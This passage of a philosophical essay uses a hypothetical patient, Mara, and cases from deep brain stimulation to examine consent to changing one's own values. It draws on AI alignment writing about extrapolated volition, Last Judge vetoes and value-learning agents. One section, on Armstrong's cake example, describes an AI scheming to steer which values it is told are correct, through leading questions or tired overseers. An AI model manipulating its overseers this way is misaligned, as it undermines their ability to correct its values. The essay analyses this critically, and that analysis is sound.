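Treatment can also change a patient, as disease did in the cases so far. Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for the tremor and stiffness of advanced Parkinson's disease. A device in the chest sends a current through electrodes in the brain, and doctors can adjust the current or turn it off. The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described one patient's dilemma in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004).

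The patient was a 62-year-old Dutch man who had had the electrodes for three years. The stimulation made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement and insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems. He could live in a nursing home, mentally sound but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

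Because the man was competent without stimulation, his doctors asked him to choose while it was off. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, so they had him legally committed.

Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares this decision to an advance directive but notes several differences. Dementia takes away a person's capacity gradually and permanently, whereas this man would lose his at once and could recover it whenever someone turned off the device. He also did not want to be manic, but accepted mania in order to be able to move. Glannon uses Dworkin's distinction to argue that the man's experiential interest in relief outweighed his critical interests in wider commitments. Dworkin ranked critical interests above experiential ones in Margo's case. The two verdicts are compatible if each person may decide which of their interests matter more, and Glannon notes that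 people do decide differently. Freud, for instance, refused anything stronger than aspirin for his painful mouth cancer until near the end, because he wanted to think clearly.

The man's choice looks like a self-binding directive, since he could not competently change his mind once the stimulation resumed. Glannon proposes that the doctors offer to stop the stimulation at some later date and ask him again. But he adds that if the man had refused this later check while competent, the doctors would have had to respect that too. This seems too permissive. The man could judge mania from experience, but he could not know what ten years of it would do to him, and occasional short pauses would burden him far less than losing his only chance to choose to end it.

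Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose making such checks routine by asking patients about future treatment twice, once with the stimulation on and once with it off. Their invented patient Margaret has epilepsy and can weigh complicated information only when her device is on, so she, unlike the Dutch man, should be consulted while treated. The check is practical because most effects of the current wear off within hours, though scarring and some small changes in the brain may remain. Many psychiatric drugs take much longer to leave the body, and the effects of brain surgery are mostly permanent.

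Another of their invented patients, Ruth, is competent with her stimulation on or off but gives different answers. She has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the stimulation on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a bigger operation that might remove the cancer. If her answers had matched, her doctors could have assumed that the stimulation had not influenced her. Because they differ, the doctors know there is a problem, but they cannot solve it by asking in which state she is competent.

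If the clinic's programme were reversible, it could put Mara in the same position. The Mara of 40 might refuse the new values, the Mara who has them might refuse to give them up, and both could explain their reasons clearly. Ruth's case offers a plausible reason to favour one side, since her low mood is an unwanted side effect of a treatment for something else. Mara's new values would be the intended result, so the clinic could not dismiss them as a side effect, and it could not treat her old values as an illness either.

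In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) look back on the case and suggest a different ethical test for such changes: whether patients experience them as disruptive or liberating. They note that divorce or widowhood can also change people's values, roles and self-image, and that such changes are not bad in themselves. Relying on the patient's experience works well for someone whom treatment frees from a compulsion she always hated, but badly if the treatment also affects the patient's judgement. Mania can feel liberating to a man who is bankrupting himself, and Mara might find it liberating to stop worrying about her son.

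### What a directive could do for Mara

The most useful lesson for Mara is to name what should trigger her directive. The Dutch woman's directive asked for euthanasia when she thought the time was right, so others had to guess when that was once she could no longer say. Patients in Quebec have to describe particular symptoms, and a self-binding directive lists warning signs that the patient has usually had before. Mara could write that the clinic must stop if she goes a month without contacting her son. But she might stop calling out of love, because he is doing better without her calls. It would be better to name the reason as well as the behaviour, for example that she no longer cares whether he is well. She can do this only for losses she can imagine. Patients with bipolar disorder know their episodes, and the man with Parkinson's disease had already been manic, but Mara has never had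 the values she is trying to guard against.

Mara would also need someone independent to decide whether a trigger had occurred. The Dutch court wanted two outside doctors, and Quebec requires two professionals to agree. Her assessor should not work for the clinic and should meet her before the programme starts, to have a basis for comparison. The assessor could then find out whether she still cares about her son, which is a question of fact, without having to decide whether she ought to.

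Present distress should limit what any directive can do. Suppose Mara expects to suffer as she loses her faith, and instructs the clinic to carry on even if she begs it to stop. If she does beg, the clinic should stop, at least until she has recovered enough to talk it over. Under both the Dutch rules and Quebec's, the patient's present state still matters, whatever she instructed earlier. But a lack of distress is a much weaker reason to continue than distress is to stop. If the programme keeps Mara content at every stage, this limit will never apply while her values are changing. It will then protect her new values, because any attempt to restore the old ones might distress her a great deal.

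A self-binding directive would suit one part of the programme well. If a session involves a drug that leaves Mara confused for six hours, she can decide beforehand how the staff should respond if she panics and tries to run into the street. During those hours she resembles the patients for whom psychiatrists designed these directives, and by evening she can say whether she wants another session.

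The rest of the programme is harder, because impaired capacity justifies much of this law. Margo's directive has a claim to govern her because she can no longer think about her life as a whole, and patients who support self-binding directives want others to overrule them during an episode because they cannot reason then. Mara's idealised self, however, is supposed to have more capacity than she has at 40. If authority always went to the self who reasons better, Mara's idealised self could overrule her for the same reason that a healthy patient can bind her manic self, and Mara would again be agreeing in advance to whatever values that self turned out to have.

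But capacity in law is a threshold, which a person either meets or fails to meet for a particular decision. Meier and D'Sa explain the test in England and Wales, in which an assessor considers whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If she cannot, the assessor must also establish that an impairment of the mind or brain is the reason. Someone who passes easily has no more right to decide than someone who only just passes, and a surgeon cannot overrule a competent patient just because he reasons better than she does.

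Mara passes this test at 40, so no idealised self can overrule her refusal merely by being cleverer. She would presumably pass it again after the programme. Passing does not depend on whose values she uses to weigh the information, so even a woman brainwashed into loving paperclips could pass. The law would therefore let Mara decide whether to enter the programme and let the changed Mara decide whether to go back, however the clinic had changed her.

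## Giving the current self a veto

None of this lets Mara judge the result at 40, because she will have changed by the time there is one. The clinic could give her a veto only if it worked out her new values before giving them to her. Suppose it learns how. It still cannot say at the outset what those values will be, but it can run a detailed computer model of Mara through the whole programme, see what values the model ends up with, and write her a description. Mara reads it at 40 and says yes or no.

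The fullest discussion of whether anyone should have this power is in Yudkowsky's (2004) essay on artificial intelligence, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky asked what goal people should give an AI far more capable than they are. If its programmers gave it their own values, their mistakes might last for ever. He proposed that it should act instead on what humanity would want if people were wiser, which comes close to agreeing in advance to whatever that turns out to be. He then had to decide who, if anyone, should be able to stop it.

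### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky adds the condition that people "had grown up farther together".

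Yudkowsky illustrates the condition about who people wish to be with the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

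The word "coherent" in the title means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and leave other matters open. The AI would not turn anyone into their idealised self, whereas the clinic would do this to Mara. But accepting either proposal means accepting wishes that nobody has seen yet.

### Distance

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

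| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Would readily agree once someone explained it | Telephoning her son less often, because he does better that way |
| Medium | Would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Giving her piano hours to helping strangers |
| Long | Would find it incomprehensible, not just outrageous or annoying | Wanting galaxy Joe's mirrored machines |

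Yudkowsky thinks friends should go only a short distance in guessing what each other would want, because people guess badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous but grants it when Fred orders it to stop arguing. He thinks giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him. The clinic has powers that no friend has, but its staff are as prone to meddling as anyone else, so there is a good case for holding it to the rule for friends.

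Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should make it easier for people's distant selves to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason anyone alive can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. He reasoned that it takes less influence to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into one. By this rule, Mara should take it seriously if an incomprehensible future self warns her not to sell the piano, but she should want much better evidence before following an instruction to fill her house with mirrors.

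This rule gives a veto to the distant self, whereas Mara wants one for her present self. Either veto would make changing harder than staying the same. The rule also depends on telling "stop" from "do this", which is not always easy. "Stop ignoring people who are starving" sounds like a warning, but Mara could obey it only by changing how she lives.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassified these rules as optional additions. He said he had confused the rules that would make a good world to live in with the starting procedure. That procedure should determine what people's extrapolated selves want, including which rules they want, and should contain as few restrictions as possible. He worried that some restrictions are almost impossible to remove. If every change to the rules requires broad agreement, so does abolishing that requirement. He allowed that the rules about distance might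 still be part of the starting procedure if they did not make the procedure too hard to improve.

This worry is reasonable, but leaving the rules out also creates a problem. If the clinic followed the same policy, Mara's idealised self would decide how cautious the clinic should be about obeying that same self.

### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky asks whether an AI's programmers should look at what it would do before they start it, and whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Others would be appalled that federal law had forced one view of black people's status on every state. Yudkowsky is sure that something about a much better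 future would horrify people today, for the same reason the present would horrify people from the past.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky edited, makes the same point with ancient Greeks. If they had programmed an AI with their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in combat. Suppose they wisely told it to act on their extrapolated wishes instead, but reviewed the result before it acted. They would be horrified to find no glorious deaths in the result, and might override it.

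These examples are less decisive than they seem. People today think a veto in 1800 would have been a mistake, but they judge this by values that developed over the following two centuries. People shaped by a worse history might have been just as glad that nobody had stopped it, which is the weakness of ratification. The example also depends on who holds the veto. An enslaved woman in 1800 might have accepted the America of 2000 at once. If only slaveholders had a veto, part of the mistake would be giving it only to them.

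There is also a strong argument for looking at the result. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing, including a moral principle, until one has seen it work better than oneself. In the Arbital article's other version of the story, the Greeks virtuously refuse to look, but their AI has an unnoticed fault and turns their world into paperclips. Someone who looks may reject a good future, but also has the chance to stop a disaster that no sane person would allow.

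### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggested a possible compromise called a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who inspects the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He was not sure an AI would need one, and thought it would be difficult to set up safely.

The judge may accept or reject the outcome, but may not ask for improvements. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge could send the outcome back with corrections, the future would gradually come to match the judge's values. A single yes or no gives the judge much less control, and a no leaves people where they were before. For the same reason, Mara could refuse the values the clinic offers, but could not ask the clinic to restore her faith and keep the rest of the set.

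Even a single decision about whether to use the veto can be hard. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that grants every individual's extrapolated wishes, including those of infants. A six-month-old baby has no wish to grow into a human adult, so the AI might help it become something else. The judge would see grieving parents, read wise philosophical defences of what had happened to their children, and then have to decide whether to shut everything down. Yudkowsky does not expect this to happen, but admits that he would not get ten out of ten such questions right.

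The Arbital article describes two ways of reducing the temptation to interfere. One puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody learns anything else from the inspection and the judge has a strong reason not to refuse lightly. The other gives the vote to the extrapolated wishes of everyone who contributed to the project. They would decide only whether the outcome was too horrible to allow, not whether they could have got something better. If they rejected it, the AI would try once more, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore everyone else if it had the power. If they rejected the second outcome too, the AI would shut down.

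Mara can usefully ask whether the result of a change would be too horrible to allow. If she may refuse whenever she would rather stay as she is, she will probably refuse most large changes. She might let herself give up the piano if she may refuse only when the result appalls her.

### Comparing the cheque with the veto

A veto can fail in two ways, by blocking a change that would have been an improvement or by allowing one that is a loss. A simple model shows how much each failure matters. Suppose the programme's result is an improvement worth *G* with probability *p*, and otherwise a loss of *L*. The veto wrongly blocks a share *a* of the improvements and lets through a share *b* of the losses. If a blocked change leaves Mara at zero, then on average:

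- the blank cheque yields *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- the veto yields *p*(1 − *a*)*G* − (1 − *p*)*bL*

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, so a loss does twice as much harm as an improvement does good. Suppose also that Mara blocks half of the improvements (*a* = 0.5) and lets through a fifth of the losses (*b* = 0.2).

| Chance of improvement | Blank cheque | Veto | Refusing the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
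| 0.4 | −8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The cheque and the veto are equally good for Mara when *p* is about 0.76. Above that, the cheque is better, because the improvements she would block with a veto are worth more than the losses she would prevent. Below about 0.44, even the veto doesn't protect her enough, and she should refuse the programme. These thresholds also depend on the stakes. If a bad result meant a loss of 100 instead of 20, the veto would be better than the cheque until *p* reached about 0.94.

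### How informed the veto would be

The veto is useful only if Mara can tell good results from bad ones. If she lets through 30 per cent of the improvements and 30 per cent of the losses, the veto is worth exactly 30 per cent of the cheque. She would then do better to accept every result if the cheque's value is positive, or to refuse the programme if it is negative. In the model, a veto can be the best of the three options only if *a* + *b* is less than 1.

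Mara's veto would be better informed than her original consent, because she would have a description of the result. If she reads that she will care mainly about strangers, she can picture that, though she will not know what living that way is like. If she will want something very far from what she wants now, she may learn almost nothing from a description, and her answer would be little better than a guess.

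A fuller explanation might help Mara judge, but it could also change the values she judges by. If she needs a year of reading and argument to make sense of the new values, she may have adopted some of them by the end. The Arbital article warns that merely inspecting a simulated future could expose people to ideas that damage their minds. A description as persuasive as the novel that turned its readers into egoists would be milder than that, but it would still be enough to undermine Mara's veto. So the clinic would have to help her understand the result without converting her, which may be impossible for some values.

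If the clinic's preview models the changed Mara in enough detail, the model might itself be conscious. Yudkowsky considers this problem for his AI and notes that forbidding conscious simulations might make predictions less accurate or bias them. If the clinic's model were conscious, Mara's refusal would no longer leave everything as it was, because someone with the new values would already exist.

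If Mara refuses, the clinic might also adjust the programme and ask again. Suppose every version it can produce is a loss, and Mara has an independent one in five chance of accepting each. The chance that she accepts at least one of three versions is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With ten versions it is 89 per cent. Yudkowsky would allow an AI's programmers about three tries, and thinks that anyone who needs more should rethink the whole approach. According to the Arbital article, this is because the version that passes after a dozen attempts is probably the first whose flaws are all hidden. Mara's contract should therefore limit how many times the clinic can ask.

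### Whose gains and losses

The model treats *G* and *L* as if everyone agreed on what counts as an improvement. If Mara measures them by her values at 40, the veto is almost certain to come out better. She would block exactly the changes that count as losses, apart from any she misunderstood, so *a* and *b* would both be close to zero. If she uses the values she would have afterwards, nearly every result might count as an improvement, and the cheque would be just as certain to come out better.

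The comparison is only interesting if Mara thinks she could be wrong by some further standard. She might believe there are truths about what matters, or that her idealised self would be a better judge. If so, *p* is her estimate of how likely the programme is to bring her closer to that standard, and *a* is the loss from her present mistakes. But different idealised selves may disagree about which results are improvements. Mara would then have to choose one of them before she could estimate either quantity, and the model provides no basis for that choice.

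### How present values protect themselves

An agent that judges everything by its present values may refuse to learn even when it doubts those values. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an AI that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The AI considers "cakes are good" and "deaths are good" equally likely, so it gives each cake or death half a point. It can also ask which is right before acting.

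If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, or to hear "death" and cause three. By its present values, it expects:

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

So it does not ask. It mistakenly counts the cake as worth only half a point, even though it would bake the cake only after learning that cakes were worth a full point. If it scored asking by the values it would have afterwards, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

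Mara makes the same mistake if she judges a life of helping strangers by how little she cares about strangers now. She would live that life only after learning something that made her care about them more.

Using later values does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the AI can predict that it will hear "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the AI prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would want to hear "cake" and might scheme to get that answer. It could ask the people it consults leading questions, or wait until they were tired. A human like Mara could also do this, by insisting on a judge from her own church or asking for a description that makes the new values sound repulsive.

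Armstrong therefore adds a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For any value *u*, and whatever the agent does:

E[P_later(*u* is correct)] = P_now(*u* is correct)

Here E is the average over what the agent might learn. If an agent can predict which way its values will move, it should already have moved them that way. This is the counterpart of van Fraassen's reflection principle for values, and like that principle, it is appropriate only for changes that come from learning.

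His other solution is to make the agent indifferent to having its values changed. When its values change, its designers subtract what it expects to achieve by the new values and add what it would have expected by the old ones. An agent that expected 6 by its old values and expects 9 by its new ones would go on expecting 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, so it has no reason to resist or seek the change. But such an agent would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. An indifferent Mara might spend all her savings on concert tickets the week before the programme, leaving nothing for the causes she would care about afterwards. Making her indifferent would also mean changing what she cares about, and the clinic would need her consent for that too.

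The argument applies less strictly to people than to Armstrong's agents, which maximise a numerical score. People have conflicting values and would welcome changes to some of them. Mara already wants to lose her envy, and her religion may teach her to distrust her own selfishness. She would probably veto changes to some of her values much more readily than changes to others.

### Giving the veto to a wiser judge

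If Mara at 40 is too biased to judge, the clinic could give the veto to an idealised version of her. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, explains why this may not help. Whoever creates the judge has to choose how to idealise it, which is the same problem the judge was meant to solve.

The post imagines designers who try to extrapolate a man named Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. They produce a clever being based on something in Steve's brain that isn't really Steve. This being understands the mistake and sees that the AI's goal is bad. But because it did not come from a human, it feels it has no right to interfere with anything humans have started, so it approves the project. The real Steve would not stop the project either, because he does not understand what is wrong with it.

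As a safeguard, the designers might require the judge to approve of the procedure that created it. The post's counterexample is Dave, a possible mind that approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave. The safeguard favours minds like his. Every reasonable version of Steve might reject a procedure that favours Daves and so fail the test, which would leave Dave to speak for Steve. Appealing to an idealised Steve to settle the matter would again be circular.

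Both cases are contrived, and they show that an extrapolated judge could fail, but not how likely that is. The post also describes a more ordinary danger, which is that the judge and the plan may share a mistaken assumption. If the clinic uses the same faulty theory of Mara's mind to design her programme and to build her judge, the judge is likely to miss the faults that matter most. The clinic could reduce this risk by having somebody else build the judge with different methods.

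The post does not reject off switches, but compares them to seat belts, which become dangerous only if drivers think wearing one makes crashes harmless. It also points out that people may disable a judge that keeps saying no, because they take its refusals for a malfunction. The clinic would face similar pressure if Mara's idealised self turned down a programme that had already cost a lot of money.

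### A veto over named outcomes

Mara could limit her veto to a short list of outcomes, such as no longer caring whether her son is well, or enjoying cruelty. This would block few improvements but let through more losses. Suppose *a* falls to 0.05 and *b* rises to 0.6, while *G* and *L* stay at 10 and 20. When *p* is 0.8, the narrow veto would yield 5.2, which is better than both the cheque and the full veto. When *p* is 0.6, it would yield 0.9, against 1.4 for the full veto. With these figures, the narrow veto is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.64 and 0.94. It may do better if the outcomes on the list are the worst ones, since the model treats all losses as equal.

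Yudkowsky refused to build a list like this into his AI. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected that humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably create a bill of rights, perhaps one that nobody could ever repeal, but he did not think the AI's programmers should write it. One correspondent objected that he wanted only to give individuals power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that building this in would still decide a disputed moral question for everyone. That reply is much weaker against Mara's list, which would restrict only what the clinic can do to her.

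She could still put the wrong things on it. Yudkowsky suggests asking what advice one would give somebody with terrible values who was building an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake, and then following that advice oneself. In his example, terrorist programmers would not want an American atheist to build his beliefs into an AI, so by the same reasoning they should not build in their own.

Mara can use this test on each item. She would probably be happy for anyone, whatever their other values, to rule out losing all concern for their child. But if she rules out losing her faith, an atheist could rule out gaining one, and she would think he was shutting himself off from the truth. A racist could likewise rule out coming to respect foreigners. So the veto on losing concern for her son passes the test and the veto on losing her faith does not, although she may find that hard to accept.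 The test is not perfect, because people with very bad values might agree on a bad rule, but it does not simply repeat the values she already has.

A list also doesn't cover outcomes she cannot imagine. Yudkowsky says he could accept handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a comprehensible reason. Mara could add a similar condition, forbidding any result unless someone can explain to her, as she is now, why she should trust it. She might not understand the new values themselves, but could be told, for example, that several differently built judges, whose reasoning she could partly follow, had all recommended them. This condition would protect her from becoming a stranger with odd tastes, but it would also keep her from the best values if nobody could give her a reason to trust them.

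## Consenting one step at a time

A small change would be easier for Mara to judge. The clinic could divide its programme into stages and let her look at the result of each one before deciding whether to go on. Some biobanks use dynamic consent, which lets donors change their answers over time. In Mara's case, however, the values she used to decide would be slightly different each time.

### Baby steps

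Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested something like this in a comment on Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*. He thought people are often badly placed to work out what is good, for example because they are busy averting a catastrophe or competing with each other. But they may still be able to describe a version of themselves they would trust more, and let that version decide how to improve further. Christiano did not want to accept a process just because people approve of it afterwards, since they might approve of almost any process they had gone through. He hoped to avoid this problem by "taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The self who is about to change gives the approval beforehand. Carlsmith agreed that people could reasonably defer to such a process over their present selves.

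In 2012 Christiano sketched a related process in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the sketch starts with a mathematical model of one human brain, which would spend centuries in a suitable environment thinking about what is good. An AI would then adopt whatever goal the modelled brain arrived at. That goal would be hard to compute but is fairly exactly defined, like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)". Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

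Agreeing in advance to accept whatever someone decides after centuries of thought is an open-ended commitment, even if that someone began as a copy of oneself. If Mara approved each stage separately, she would make a series of smaller commitments instead and could stop at any stage.

She would also understand what she was signing. At 40 she cannot imagine wanting galaxy Joe's mirrored machines, but she can imagine giving up one evening of practice a week to work in a shelter. After a few months, she could imagine giving up two. If the third of twenty stages made her colder towards her son, she would probably notice while she still minded. If the clinic made all twenty changes at once, that fault would be mixed in with nineteen other changes, and by then she might not think it was a fault.

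Christiano expected the simplest version of his method to lose its value after a few steps. The first steps fix the most obvious problems, such as exhaustion or fear, and after that people have to decide which kinds of idealisation are best. He also thought that even the easy steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and an early step can change the balance between them. If the clinic began by strengthening Mara's curiosity, it would influence the second stage more than her devotion would.

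### Gandhi's pills

The main objection to small steps comes from a story that the writer Scott Alexander told in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and does not want anyone to die. The buyer then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left, he would behave much as before and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. The buyer then makes the same offer again.

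After careful thought, the original Gandhi might agree to take five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he is sure he would keep to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the original reluctance to murder, and he thinks that falling to 90 per cent would be no disaster. If each Gandhi is willing to become 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, none of them stops, and the last one goes on to kill people.

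Unlike Mara, Gandhi changes for the buyer's money and never thinks that a less pacifist version of himself would be wiser. Christiano's selves approve each step because they trust the next self more. But approving only of improvements does not prevent drift, because each change can also alter the standard used to judge the next one. Suppose Mara gives away 10 per cent of her income and thinks she ought to give 12. The first stage brings her to 12 per cent, and she then thinks she ought to give 14. If this continues, she will be giving away half her income after twenty stages. Mara saw the next stage as an improvement every time, but at the start she would have thought that giving away half seriously wronged her son.

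The first Mara might have been mistaken about that, but her successors' approval is poor evidence that she was, because each Mara could just as easily have approved of the next change if her giving had been falling. Five cuts of 2 points each would have brought it down to nothing.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each stage leaves Mara with a 95 per cent resemblance to the self just before it, as in the example of her weakening connections.

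| Stages completed | Resemblance to the previous self | Resemblance to Mara at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% |

The clinic will never find a reason to stop if it only checks that Mara closely resembles who she was one stage earlier. If it instead requires at least 80 per cent resemblance to the original Mara, it has to stop after four stages.

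Making the stages smaller would not solve this, though it would make each change easier to understand. If each stage took 1 per cent instead of 5, Mara could go through 22 of them before reaching the 80 per cent limit, but a hundred would leave her with about 37 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every stage pushes her in the same direction. If the changes were equal in size but random in direction, many would partly cancel out. Twenty of them would typically leave her about as far from where she started as four or five changes in the same direction (the square root of 20 is roughly 4.5). Gandhi's buyer always pays for less pacifism, so none of the changes cancel out. Before she starts, Mara should find out whether anything at the clinic steadily pushes clients in one direction, such as a creed that all the staff share or a bonus for each client who finishes.

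### Judging the steps or the end

When every step looks acceptable and the end looks terrible, we have to give up one of these judgements. Armstrong discusses a similar conflict in *Integral versus differential ethics*. Most people think it is good to add happy lives to the world, and not bad to share happiness more fairly. But suppose someone repeatedly adds people whose lives are barely worth living to a small, very happy population, and evens out everyone's happiness each time. The result is an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living. The "repugnant conclusion" is the claim that this population would be better than the original one.

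*Integral vs differential ethics, continued* (2015) distinguishes two ways of responding to an argument made in steps. Someone who reasons "differentially" accepts the conclusion because each step seems sound. Someone who reasons "integrally" judges the end result directly, and can reject it without knowing which step was wrong. Stepwise consent is differential, while the veto over a predicted result was integral, because Mara would have compared the final values directly with her own.

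Neither judging each step nor judging the end result is always right. A student who has checked every line of a long proof should accept its conclusion, even a surprising one, because the rules of logic stay the same throughout. The rules Mara uses to judge each step may change along the way. If she had been convinced at each stage by learning how strangers live, and could still explain her reasons to her 40-year-old self, she would have some justification for trusting the steps over her first reaction to the end result. Gandhi has no such justification, because he learns nothing from taking the pills.

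Gandhi could also look further ahead. If he knows that after five pills he will want five more, and so on, then taking the first pill will probably lead him to take them all. He would not murder for $1 million or for $100 million, so he should refuse the first pill unless he can be sure of stopping.

The clinic should therefore tell Mara, before the first stage, how many earlier clients finished the programme. If 97 of the last 100 who began did so, that is material to her decision, even though she can legally leave at any point. She would be consenting only to a small change, which would probably lead to a large one. The clinic should also admit that the figure does not show whether those clients continued because the programme was good or because it had weakened their wish to stop.

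### A line fixed in advance

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a stopping place before he starts, so that he can still keep some of the money. He could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself to keep it, he could give a friend his most valuable possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls this kind of stopping place a "Schelling fence", after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as special. The Gandhi who has taken five pills will want a new fence at 90 per cent, so the old one is useful only if it still stops him.

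The threat might not work on someone whose values have changed. Suppose Mara left her savings with her sister, who was to give them to a famine charity if Mara went beyond the fourth stage. At 40 she would hate to lose the money, but if the first four stages made her care more about strangers, she might be delighted to see it go. It would be safer for the clinic to promise to stop. This is easier to enforce than a self-binding directive, because the clinic only has to refuse to continue and does not have to treat anyone against her will. (She could still go to another clinic.)

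It also matters where the line is. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game late at night, always for just ten more minutes. Midnight is a good place to stop because it is a natural boundary, and a player who plays past it will probably play all night. Someone who doesn't think about stopping until 12:01 has no such obvious line. Mara would probably find it easier to stop "before any session that deals with religion" than at 80 per cent resemblance.

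Nobody knows how to measure that percentage, because it depends on how much weight her faith gets, as does the count of her connections. She could fix the weights at 40, but she might not know how much her faith matters to her until she starts to lose it.

A looser limit would rule out changes that make a person's values simpler. A commenter proposed this in the discussion of Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, and Armstrong recalled suggesting something similar. This limit would stop Mara from settling the conflict between caring about her family and caring about strangers by ceasing to care about one of them. But another commenter gave the example of someone who has different moral rules for people of different races. If he applied the same rules to everybody, his morality would become simpler, and most people would say it had improved.

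Any fixed comparison with the original limits how far Mara can change, whether she is becoming kinder or more cruel. If her values at 40 were badly mistaken and correcting them would take ten good stages, the 80 per cent rule would allow her only four. She might accept this limit for the sake of safety, but she would be giving up most of the improvement she wanted.

### Other safeguards

Mara could combine a fixed limit with other precautions, which would protect her against different things.

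| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed in advance | Endless drift by small steps | Bad changes within the limit |
| Record or copy of the original values | Forgetting what has changed | Indifference to what was lost |
| Waiting period | Decisions made in a passing mood | Lasting changes of value |
| Reversible stages | Harm that she still recognises as harm | Losses that she no longer minds |
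| Outside reviewers | Faults that the programme has hidden from her | Mistakes that the reviewers share |

At 40, Mara could write a letter explaining why prayer matters to her, and her later self could read it before each decision. But she might read it fondly, as adults read their old diaries, and agree to the next step anyway. A computer model of the original Mara would be harder to ignore because it could argue with her. However, explaining the later stages to the model might change its values too, so the clinic would need a fresh copy for each decision.

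A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested having several "explorer" copies of a person follow a dangerous line of thought in a locked room and write down their conclusion. A "supervisor" copy would read it only if every explorer passed a lie-detector test while claiming not to have met any mind-corrupting idea. The test would catch an explorer who was hiding something, but not one that the idea had sincerely converted, because that explorer would believe it was telling the truth.

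Waiting is most useful when the stage has clouded Mara's judgement, for example with a drug whose effects last a week. It also gives her son time to notice changes she has missed. But if a stage has permanently weakened her faith, a year's wait may only let her get used to living without it.

Outside reviewers can make the same mistake as Mara if they compare each stage only with the one before. A reviewer who approves stage twelve because little has changed since stage eleven adds almost nothing. Reviewers should compare her with the record made at the start. Some should also be new to the clinic, because people who have spent years among its clients may have come to find those clients' values normal.

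### Why going back is not enough

If the stages are reversible, Mara can undo any change she dislikes. This protects her against headaches, misery or a lost ability to concentrate, because she would still want to be rid of them. But if she stops caring about music, she may also stop wanting to care about it. She would then have no reason to accept a reversal, even if the clinic offered one that was free and perfectly reliable.

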